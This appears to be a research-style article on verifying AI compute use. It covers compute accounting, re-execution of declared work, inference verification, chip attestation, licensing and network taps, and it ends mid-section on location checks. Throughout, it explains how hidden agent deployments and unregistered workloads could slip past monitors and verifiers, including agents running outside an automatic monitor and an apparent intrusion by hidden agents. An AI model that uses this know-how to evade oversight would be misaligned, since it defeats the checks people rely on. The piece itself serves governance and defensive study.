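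By these estimates, 1% of OpenAI's computing in 2024 cost about $68 million, roughly a seventh of what it spent on final training runs. An overseer who watched only those runs would have seen about 7% of the total. Most of the rest was research, where computing needs change from week to week and an outsider can't easily tell how much a project should have used.

The same division also limits what a hidden team could achieve, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, has a leading company using 5–10% of its computing to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If the hidden team divided its 1,000 chips in the same proportions, 125 to 220 of them would run agents, which at the generous rate of 20 agents per chip makes 2,500 to 4,400 agents. A team of that size could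 pursue a narrow project, but it could not keep pace with the company's research, which would have up to a hundred times as many chips.

### Why ever smaller shares will matter

A given job takes fewer chips if they are newer. By Nvidia's figures, about 25 GB300s could run the 1,400 coding agents that take 1,000 H200s, and a single rack of 72 could run over 4,000. SemiAnalysis found a smaller gain in its chat test. At 50 tokens per second per user, *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 tokens per second for the B300, which is closely related to the GB300. That is less than twice the H200's figure, although the maximum at any speed was about five times as high.

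Better software gets more work out of the chips a company already owns. Artificial Analysis saw setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip after a round of improvements. Models also become more efficient. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included.

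Meanwhile the largest developers keep expanding. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Suppose that the example company's computing also triples each year, and that efficiency gains cut the computing needed for a given job to a third each year. The share of the company's capacity that this job needs is then:

share after *t* years = 1% ÷ (3 × 3)ᵗ

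It is 0.11% after one year and 0.012% after two. The second factor of three is an assumption, but any steady gain would also make the figure fall each year. A verifier whose error margin stayed at 1% would miss more every year.

Efficiency gains matter most when the danger depends on a fixed level of ability, such as the skill needed to break into a power company. A hidden team trying to overtake the rest of the industry would still need a substantial share of the frontier's computing power, because efficiency gains help its competitors too.

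### Whether small hidden uses need detecting

Most proposals for verifying AI rules don't cover such small uses. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of thousands of chips, which already excludes the example company's 1,000, and they suggest that the threshold could in practice be as high as hundreds of thousands. They argue that a lower threshold would cover smaller computing centers and even consumer hardware, and would make government overreach more likely.

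They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even in a small deployment. They think only two of their six kinds of check might cover small deployments: security features built into chips, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. They doubt that whistleblowing or interviews would reveal a small deployment, and it could fall within the error margins of power meters and similar sensors.

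One reply is that small hidden uses of compute don't need detecting. Most would probably be harmless, since the most likely motives are commercial. An attack would also have to get past its targets' defences, and those targets have to prepare for capable AI anyway. Epoch AI expects new abilities to become widely available without restrictions less than a year after they appear at the frontier.

The July break-in at Hugging Face gives this reply only limited support. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own models, so Hugging Face's defences did detect the agents, but they did not keep them out. Based on Artificial Analysis' results, 1,000 H200s could run more agents at once than could have produced the 1,196 transcripts METR received.

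The expected spread of frontier abilities is also less reassuring when a company has a much stronger unreleased model. Banks and software companies can test their defences against the models they can get, but they may learn little about how those defences would hold up against the hidden one. A small number of agents running that model could be more dangerous than a much larger number running a public one.

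Outside defences can't stop work that stays inside the company. If it became feasible to train a secret loyalty into a model, customers would install the altered model themselves, and the training might take no more chip-hours than ordinary fine-tuning. Internal safeguards might also miss hidden work. Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on its main platform before the action takes effect, and about 50 cases a week reach a human reviewer. Agents that ran outside that platform would face neither check unless the people hiding them set one up.

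## Compute accounting: matching declared work to the chips' capacity

A job that appears in no log still takes up time on chips. A verifier who knows how many chips a company has can calculate how much work they could have done in a month, subtract what the company declared, and see how much is left over. This is compute accounting, and its basic equation is:

capacity = verified declared work + verified idle time + unexplained remainder

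The example company has 73 million chip-hours a month. Suppose meters on its servers show that the chips were idle for 5% of that time, or 3.65 million chip-hours, and the verifier has confirmed 68.62 million chip-hours of declared work. That leaves 730,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, which is the full monthly capacity of 1,000 chips.

The company can leave some remainder, as long as it shows that the remainder is too small for whatever the rules forbid. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a remainder of 730,000 chip-hours in a month would comfortably rule out such a run in that month, but not 1,000 chips running agents around the clock.

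If a company doesn't declare a cluster, both the cluster's capacity and its work are missing from the accounts, so the declared work still matches the declared capacity. The verifier therefore needs a separate count of the company's chips, for example from purchase records or inspections.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) outline the approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Data centers would keep a registry of what their chips do, a verifier would confirm the entries, and the data centers would then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart admit that this last step is harder than it sounds. They cite a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit for the idea of re-running part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues supplied much of the missing detail in 2025, including formulas.

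In 2024, Heim and colleagues used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a customer's jobs had used on a particular cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that they use the term differently, to mean comparing all the available computing with all its declared uses. An estimate for one customer can be accurate, but it doesn't cover other jobs on the same chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose something closer to the earlier meaning, in which auditors would examine how much capacity cloud providers had supplied to their customers.

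### Method A: assume the declared work ran efficiently

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the balance. In the simplest, the verifier counts the hours in which chips were active and converts the declared work into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

An H100 can in theory do 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore accounts for about 70 million chip-hours if the verifier assumes 40% utilization, but only about 62 million at 45%. The verifier can calculate a training run's operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, so the utilization figure is the main source of error.

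The table applies the formula to the example company, on the assumption that its chips were active all month.

| Utilization the verifier assumes | Utilization the company achieved | Hidden work, in chip-hours | Remainder the verifier calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | none | 8.1 million (11%) |
| 45% | 40% | 0.73 million | 8.8 million (12%) |
| 40% | 45% | 8.1 million | none |
| 40% | 40.4% | 0.73 million | none |

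If an honest company's utilization is five percentage points lower than the verifier assumed, it cannot account for 8.1 million chip-hours, about 11 times the amount the verifier is trying to detect. A company whose utilization is five points higher than assumed can hide the same number of chip-hours while its declared work appears to account for all of its capacity. It could hide the work of 1,000 chips by exceeding the assumed utilization by less than half a point.

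The verifier can't rely on the utilization a company reports, because a company that hides work and a company that wastes time both have chip-hours they can't explain, and both will blame inefficient software. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume a high utilization. To avoid too many false alarms, they suggest estimating what is achievable in practice and giving companies technical help to reach it, perhaps with compensation, though between rival states this help would mean handing over technology.

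Large training runs are the easiest to check, since they commonly reach around 50% utilization. Across all kinds of work, Baker and colleagues estimate that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%. It is especially variable for inference, where generating replies faster sharply reduces a chip's total output, so a declared number of tokens could represent very different amounts of chip time. Research experiments are even harder to check, because few have a comparable job to measure them against.

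An 11% remainder would still limit what a company could hide. At 8.1 million chip-hours a month, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost nine months, but training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about ten days.

### Method B: infer the operations from power use

The verifier can also estimate how many operations the chips did from the electricity they drew:

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

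Suppose an H100 draws 700 watts while doing 396 trillion operations per second, which is 40% of its peak. It then does about 565 billion operations per joule. If a meter recorded 2.52 million joules over an hour, the verifier would conclude that the chip had done about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The number of operations a chip performs per joule depends on the work. Chips also use power to move data, and they lose some through leakage. Numerical precision, cooling and clock speed matter too, and running a chip faster takes disproportionately more power. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, a variation at least as large as the share of computing the verifier is looking for in the example.

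Baker and colleagues think careful modelling might make the error small for any given workload. But the verifier doesn't know in advance which workload ran, and the same reading may imply different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or answering users.

Once the verifier has a total, it compares it with the declared work:

operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

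MFU counts only the operations a model needs, each of them once, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts everything the chip does, including repeats. Developers often repeat calculations in training because they discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, and two of those go into the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do roughly eight FLOP instead of six.

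A verifier who allowed for no repeats would then find a quarter of an honest company's operations unexplained. If the verifier allowed for a full repeat and the company did none, the company could use a quarter of its operations for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a maximum ratio. Forbidding repeats would make training much less efficient. Inference normally has none, so the power method suits inference better.

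The verifier also has to decide where to measure. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip precisely might require changes to the design of thousands of servers. Chips could also sign reports of their own work, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these reports into verified totals.

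### Method C: match each job's physical signature

Different jobs leave different patterns in a chip's power use over time and in the data moving in and out of it. The verifier can count the chip-hours whose pattern fits a declared job that it has already checked:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

The verifier can learn what pattern to expect by running the job on similar hardware that it trusts, or the company can predict the pattern by modelling the job. The verifier then doesn't need to know how efficient the job was, because even a slow job counts as explained if its pattern matches the expected one.

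The main doubt is whether a company could run a job in fewer chip-hours without changing the job's pattern, which would free the remaining hours for other work. Baker and colleagues say researchers need to find out whether this is feasible. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from measurements such as power use will be difficult when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples from the cluster it is checking.

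Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not the data needed for a large training run spread over many groups. This would do little to prevent hidden agents, since agents can work through text.

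Signatures could also make up for a weakness of Method A. If the company's engineers find a way to exceed the assumed utilization, the new software may produce a different power pattern. The verifier would then know that its assumption was out of date, even if it could not tell what the spare hours were for.

### Checking that declared work took place

A company that can overstate how much work it did can hide any gap between its declared work and its chips' capacity, whichever method the verifier uses. The main safeguard is re-execution, in which the verifier picks random pieces of declared work, runs them again and compares the results.

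For inference, a piece of work is a prompt with its answer. For training, the company hands over a transcript containing the code, the data and the saved checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether it arrives at the later one. Baker and colleagues credit this method, known as proof-of-learning, to a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues.

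The verifier only has to repeat a small part of the run. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. Repeating 30 segments takes 3% of the original compute.

Re-running the declared work and getting the same result does not prove that the company did the work in the way it claims. Baker and colleagues describe a distinction that Choi and colleagues drew in 2023 between faithful and unique transcripts. A transcript is faithful if running the declared work produces the declared results. It is unique if the company could not realistically have produced it except by doing that work. Re-execution tests only whether a transcript is faithful, so establishing uniqueness takes further checks.

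Some of these checks make a transcript harder to design in advance, for example by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data. Others test for features of real training, such as stronger memorization of recent data than of older data, and no sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints. Testing every segment for jumps also helps catch transcripts assembled from several runs, because a random sample of segments would probably miss the few places where the runs join.

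Researchers have done only limited experiments on these checks. Random data order also doesn't work when the model generates new training data as it learns, which is how DeepSeek taught R1 to reason at length. In that case, Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the company produced the data, but they don't have a tested method.

A company might also report its results truthfully but overstate the computing they took. It could count work twice, include pointless calculations, or claim more computing than it used to produce an output. To catch double counting, the verifier can search for near-identical submissions. To catch pointless calculations, it can inspect the code and check whether models perform as well as expected from their declared training. To catch shortcuts, it can ask for intermediate values from inside the model, which a company that took a shortcut may not have. Baker and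 colleagues consider pointless calculations the hardest of these to rule out.

Re-execution and the balance reinforce each other. Forging a convincing transcript may take a lot of computing, and the company would have to explain those chip-hours too. But if the balance already has a large unexplained remainder, the company can hide the chip-hours spent on forgery there, so poor accounting also weakens the checks on declared work.

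Practical problems remain even when the company is honest. The verifier needs the model's weights and data to repeat the work, and the company will not want to hand them over. The usual answer is a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Re-running inference also requires the company to keep users' prompts. Storage costs only around 0.01% as much as processing the data, but some customers pay for services that don't keep their data.

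Baker and colleagues consider letting small customers vouch for their own use. They concede that these customers might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one answered them, which would make the accounting less precise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists the verification of computing workloads and proof-of-learning among the field's unsolved problems.

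### Re-running inference when the answers vary

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often give different answers, even with deliberate randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs.

Rounding can make the same model give different outputs when it is rerun on the same input. Suppose a chip rounds to three digits after every addition and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too. A company that had secretly used a cheaper model could therefore blame rounding when the outputs don't match.

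Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to tell rounding errors from cheating. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the company and the verifier first agree on a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The verifier then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the copy can process many tokens at once. At each position, the verifier compares the company's token with the one its copy would have picked. More than 98% match. For the rest, a score measures how much higher the verifier's copy rated its own token than the company's.

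The team tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens from each setup. With 300 tokens, the scores almost perfectly separated honest output from the output of a version made cheaper to run by rounding its weights to four bits. A subtler change, in the precision of the model's stored working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard score did not detect the smallest changes when honest output came from two types of chip, but it did when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the company.

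Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-positive rate of 1%. A verifier who tested 1,000 honest batches at that rate would expect ten false alarms, so a single failure would not prove cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same kind of score to look for secret information leaving through a model's answers, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. *IMMACULATE* (2026), also a statistical method, compares each answer with an ideal calculation at full precision, on the principle that honest rounding errors follow a stable pattern, unlike the errors from a substituted model.

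*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this variation isn't random. In Cankaya's tests on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the hardware and software stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. A verifier should therefore be able to reproduce the output exactly if they know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the company split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together.

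Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the chips' rounding. For one part of a small model, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values correctly. With exact predictions, the verifier can apply a pass-or-fail test, and the company cannot blame a mismatch on noise.

Checking takes a modest amount of computing power because the number of samples doesn't depend on how much work the company did. If 0.1% of its records are false, 3,200 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors running continuously would be enough. The repeated runs on real chips covered mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models, but the imitation program does not yet cover them. None of the work covers training or other manufacturers'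 chips.

Exact matching could reveal undeclared work that shares a chip with declared work, which most tests of declared work cannot do. Rounding can depend on how many requests a chip processes together, so a secret request added to a batch may change the last digits of the declared answers. This effect is unreliable. It disappeared in Cankaya's experiments when the model was reading long inputs, and some developers now use software that gives the same results for any batch size. Exact matching also cannot detect undeclared work on chips that run no declared work.

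Cryptographic proofs would let a verifier check an answer without seeing the weights or repeating the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing one is still slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about half an hour, including preparation, to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The company commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen parts, which gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof. Even a full proof would only confirm that a declared answer was correct, and the verifier would still have to judge how the chips' remaining capacity was used.

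### Judging the remainder by its error

Nuclear inspectors have a name for such a remainder. At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes and equipment and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore become suspicious only if the result is clearly larger than they would expect if no one had diverted any material.

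This can leave a wide margin of error. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, it expects a measurement error of about 1%. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and took stock once would have an error of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA uses for a bomb. So inspectors take stock more often and also use cameras and seals.

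The same reasoning shows how accurate compute accounting would have to be for the example company. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution, and the verifier sets its alarm so that an honest company triggers it 5% of the time.

| Error in the balance (one standard deviation) | Remainder that triggers the alarm | Chance of detecting 1,000 hidden chips out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of capacity | 8.2% | 7% |
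| 1% of capacity | 1.6% | 26% |
| 0.3% of capacity | 0.5% | 95% |

With an error of 5%, the alarm is only slightly more likely to go off for a company hiding chips than for an honest one. To detect 1,000 hidden chips reliably, the verifier has to reduce the error to about 0.3% of capacity. A method that relies on assumed utilization does not seem capable of that accuracy.

Averaging over several months reduces independent errors, but not a mistake that is repeated every month. If its errors were independent, a verifier with a monthly error of 1% could average 12 balances and bring the error down to about 0.3%. But a verifier that has assumed the wrong utilization will probably make the same mistake every month. The company's engineers can also improve utilization over the year, so an assumption that was right in January may leave room for hidden work by June. Nuclear inspectors have an easier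 task in this respect, because an operator can't change how much a given piece of plutonium weighs.

### When the remainder is ambiguous

Suppose the verifier cannot explain 11% of the example company's chip-hours. The company may be hiding a large project, or its software may be slower than the verifier assumed. Baker and colleagues list several responses, from mild to severe. They were considering agreements between states, but a regulator with the necessary powers could take similar steps.

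The verifier would normally first ask the company for an explanation, which might be a failed training run or a month of badly optimised experiments. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions, so that the parties can settle misunderstandings before they become accusations.

If the explanation isn't convincing, the verifier can sample more chips, repeat more of the declared work and interview more staff in the part of the company where the gap arose. The IAEA does something similar when it has a plant remeasure its whole stock, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as an advantage because it gives the company a reason to keep its records in order.

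For the example company, the verifier could repeat some of the experiments that supposedly ran slowly and time them. If they take as long as the company says, the verifier has reason to assume lower utilization for that kind of work. The verifier would still have to consider whether the company wrote slow code on purpose. An engineer who knows the field might be able to judge whether a team under pressure would have tolerated such slow code.

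The verifier could also ask to see more than the rules normally allow. For example, a confidential test that might ordinarily return only a yes or a no could return a few kilobytes instead. That could settle many questions and would be far too little to leak a large model's weights. People could then examine the company's declarations directly, starting with employees who already know the work. As a last resort, the verifier's own staff would read the code, which would expose the company's secrets to them.

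In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some or all of its known clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips, but a side cluster would keep running. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day.

Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, or penalties imposed only some of the time. Without them, a company could build up a serious violation from many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. But if an honest company has a 5% chance of triggering the alarm each month, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of triggering it at least once in a year. A fine for every alarm would therefore punish nearly half of honest companies each year.

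## Hardware attestation and monitoring devices

In compute accounting, the verifier has to estimate how heavily chips were used, and a small error in that estimate can hide 1,000 chips. A chip could instead record its own activity and sign the record, so that the company could not change it before passing it on. Current chips can sign statements about their identity and software. Signing a full record of their activity would require new features, and the verifier would still learn nothing about chips it didn't know existed.

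### How a chip proves its identity and software

Attestation relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, where even the chip's owner should not be able to read it. The chip signs data with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving outsiders the public key before the chip takes any measurements, so that the company cannot substitute a different key later.

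When the chip powers on, a feature called secure boot checks its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The manufacturer signs each approved version, and the chip will not start with any other.

The chip then measures the firmware it has loaded by computing a hash of it, like the hashes in an append-only log. It puts this measurement in a report with its identity and a random number that the verifier has just sent, and signs the whole report. The verifier makes three checks.

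| The verifier checks that | If the check fails |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the chip's public key | Another device produced the report, or someone altered it |
| The random number is the one just sent | The report may be an old one |
| The measurement matches a known-good value | The chip has loaded different or outdated firmware |

Nvidia offers these checks in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data center chips. A program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values it produced when it built the firmware. The customer sees a pass or fail result for each chip, daily or on demand. Attestation through this service works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on older chips such as the H100.

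A chip that passes attestation is genuine and has approved firmware and settings. The result would be the same whether the chip had been serving a model to customers or training an unlisted one. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also reports how busy each chip is, but Nvidia describes the chip's signature only as part of the integrity check.

Confidential computing lets attestation cover the program as well as the firmware. It runs the program in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Companies mainly use this to protect data on rented machines, and owners can run the same chips with the protection switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier assessment that nobody can yet verify workloads in detail this way without seeing the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting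 closer. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, as nearly all large AI jobs are. They added that Nvidia planned to support such jobs in its next generation of chips.

### Recording what a chip does

To record use, a chip needs a meter that its owner cannot reset. O'Gara and colleagues list several things it could measure, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, and energy. Modern chips already track many of these. One proposal they cite would use clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and relatively hard to tamper with.

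A meter that counts clock cycles shows how long a chip ran, but the verifier still has to assume how efficiently it ran. Counting arithmetic operations removes the need for that assumption, but the count includes calculations that the developer repeated to save memory, so some uncertainty remains.

Suppose each chip issues a signed receipt every hour with its identity, the time, a running total of its operations and the fingerprints of the code and weights it loaded. Baker and colleagues use the term workload certificates for hardware-backed records of this kind. The verifier can add them up:

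total work = sum over all chips of (closing reading − opening reading)

With a running total, losing one receipt does not hide any work. Suppose a chip's meter reads 500.0 at noon, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The one o'clock receipt is missing, and the two o'clock reading is 502.8. The verifier still knows that the chip did 2.8 units of work in those two hours, about what an H100 does at 40% utilization, but doesn't know which code ran in the first hour.

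The example company's 100,000 chips would issue 73 million receipts a month. At 200 bytes each, the receipts would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The company might not want to hand them all over, because they would reveal when its projects started and how large they were. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal for combining such reports, outsiders would see only a conclusion, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train.

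### What a missing receipt proves

Receipts show what the reporting chips did. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a company could report selectively unless the verifier knows which devices belong to a cluster. A missing receipt is evidence only if the verifier has a register of all the company's chips, compiled from sources such as sales records, and if every chip on it has to report on schedule:

missing receipts = registered chips × hours − receipts received

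If the register lists 100,000 chips and the company reports on only 99,000, the verifier will be missing 730,000 receipts at the end of the month, or 730 for each unreported chip. If the register was copied from the company's own list of 99,000, the verifier won't notice a gap, because it doesn't expect receipts from the other 1,000 chips.

| Form of shadow deployment | What attestation of firmware shows | What workload certificates could add | What stays hidden |
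|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered workload | The chips pass as normal | Operations, or code, that match no declared job | Work that passes for part of a declared job |
| Side cluster | Nothing, if the chips never report | Missing receipts, if the chips are on the register | Chips that are not on the register or cannot issue receipts |
| Unlisted model copy | Nothing | An unknown fingerprint when someone loads the copy | A copy in storage |

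Fingerprints would help most with jobs too small for a monthly balance to detect, such as fine-tuning. The receipts for such a job would contain the fingerprints of the code and the weights, and the altered weights would have a new fingerprint the next time anyone loaded them. But research teams produce new weights constantly, and a fingerprint cannot show whether a change was harmless, so the verifier would have to ask about every unknown fingerprint or test the model it belongs to.

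Receipts can also be missing for innocent reasons. If 2% of the company's chips are out of service on an average day, 2,000 chips will produce no receipts, twice as many as the company is hiding in the example. The verifier would therefore need the right to inspect any chip with missing receipts, or what is left of it.

Another solution is to make chips stop working unless their use is reported, much as Chrome rejects website certificates that haven't been logged. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version called offline licensing, in which a signed file, the licence, allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work. The chip's meter counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence. Each licence has a number, so a chip can reject one it has already used. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

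Licences would cap unrecorded work, because the chips could do no more than the total of all the licences issued. If the company declared 99,000 chips but requested licences for 100,000, the licence provider would notice. Larger licences would allow more unrecorded work before a chip needed a new one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. On that schedule, 1,000 silent chips could run for 2.2 million chip-hours before they stopped, more than three quarters of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

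Licences have no effect on chips built without the feature. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are making such chips in growing numbers, so each year of delay in adding the feature leaves more of them in use. A company planning a side cluster would therefore have a reason to keep its old chips.

### The company has the chips

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation schemes. The company under inspection has constant physical access, skilled engineers, and perhaps a strong motive to do the same.

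Attestation normally protects a machine's user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues stress that when it is used to oversee AI developers, the user may be the attacker, so protections that work well in ordinary data centers may be inadequate. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling.

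A stolen private key is more dangerous than a missing receipt, because whoever has the key can sign false reports that pass every check.

Physical inspections could reduce this risk. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-resistant hardware from tamper-evident hardware, which lets an inspector quickly see if someone has interfered with it. They also distinguish attackers who don't care about being caught from those who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden. A company running a shadow deployment is in the second group, so visible signs of tampering would be a serious deterrent. If the company had interfered with 1,000 of its chips, examining 300 at random would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that the inspector can choose from all the chips and recognises the damage.

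### Devices outside the chip

Some proposals put the monitoring in separate equipment, which the verifier could help to design and seal.

| Device | What it observes or limits | Can it be fitted to existing chips? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap between chips | Data that chips exchange during a job | Yes, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware nearby | Work on a chip that exchanges no data with others; clusters without taps |
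| Network tap at the data center's boundary | All traffic in and out | Yes | Work whose results stay inside |
| Secure enclosure with its own processor (FlexHEG) | Everything entering or leaving the chip, and some of its internal state | One version probably can | Chips outside such enclosures |
| Bandwidth limit between groups of chips | Limits the data that can pass between groups | Yes, with minor changes | What each group is doing |

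A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so taps between chips could expose an undeclared job. The verifier's central task is to show, from all the traffic inside a cluster, that the cluster did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2025.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a tap for every link between a data center and the outside world. The tap must capture all traffic while adding as little delay as possible. A separate cluster would then replay the recorded inputs to check that they produce exactly the recorded outputs.

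The design is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and does not directly prevent the work itself. Agents writing code for engineers elsewhere would produce traffic at the boundary, but a hidden training run could finish without producing any, as long as the new model stayed inside. The proposal suggests taps inside the cluster as a further defence. It also assumes that someone else makes sure the building contains no secret communication devices.

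In the design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) by Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data going to and from the chip must pass through this processor, which can check the data, sign statements about it and, if its owners or regulators choose, block work that breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys and may also disable the chip permanently.

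FlexHEG does not yet exist as a product. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can apply. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. The enclosure would have to let heat out without creating an opening for tampering, and technicians would need a way to deal with a faulty chip.

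Limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass through a connection, is a simpler measure. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with only a slow link to the outside. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the group needs to send only about 0.5 megabytes a second, so a link of 10 megabytes a second would be ample.

Training one model across many groups takes far more data. In ordinary training, each group calculates how every weight should change and shares the result with the others. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at two bytes each, that is 3.2 terabytes:

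3.2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days

A large training run needs thousands of these exchanges, so it would take decades. Inference would continue at nearly full speed. The example company's 1,000 hidden chips would form about eight such groups and could still run as many agents as before. One group could also fine-tune a model on a billion tokens in about an hour and a half, if the model fit in its memory.

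Bandwidth limits may also become less effective against training, because researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often or in compressed form. Developers want these methods anyway, to train across several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training a significant problem for any rule that exempts smaller clusters.

The limits on how many chips can connect could be fixed or adjustable. In a fixed group, each chip can connect only to the others in the group, which makes it awkward to replace a broken one. With an adjustable cap, chips check each other's identity before exchanging data, and only an authorised body can raise the number allowed to connect. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to link groups meant to be separate. Falsifying the meters would be harder, because the company would have to compromise every chip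 whose work it wanted to hide.

Sensors could also help monitor how chips are used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include training hidden within declared inference, the kind of unregistered workload a verifier would want to find. Even if a method works on one carefully instrumented chip, it would still need to be tested in a cluster of thousands, where the owner might be trying to mislead the verifier.

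### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The most widely used system of this kind checks where chips are, because the United States wants to prevent smugglers from taking them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which developers have demonstrated on H100s. A server in a known place contacts the chip, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

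greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

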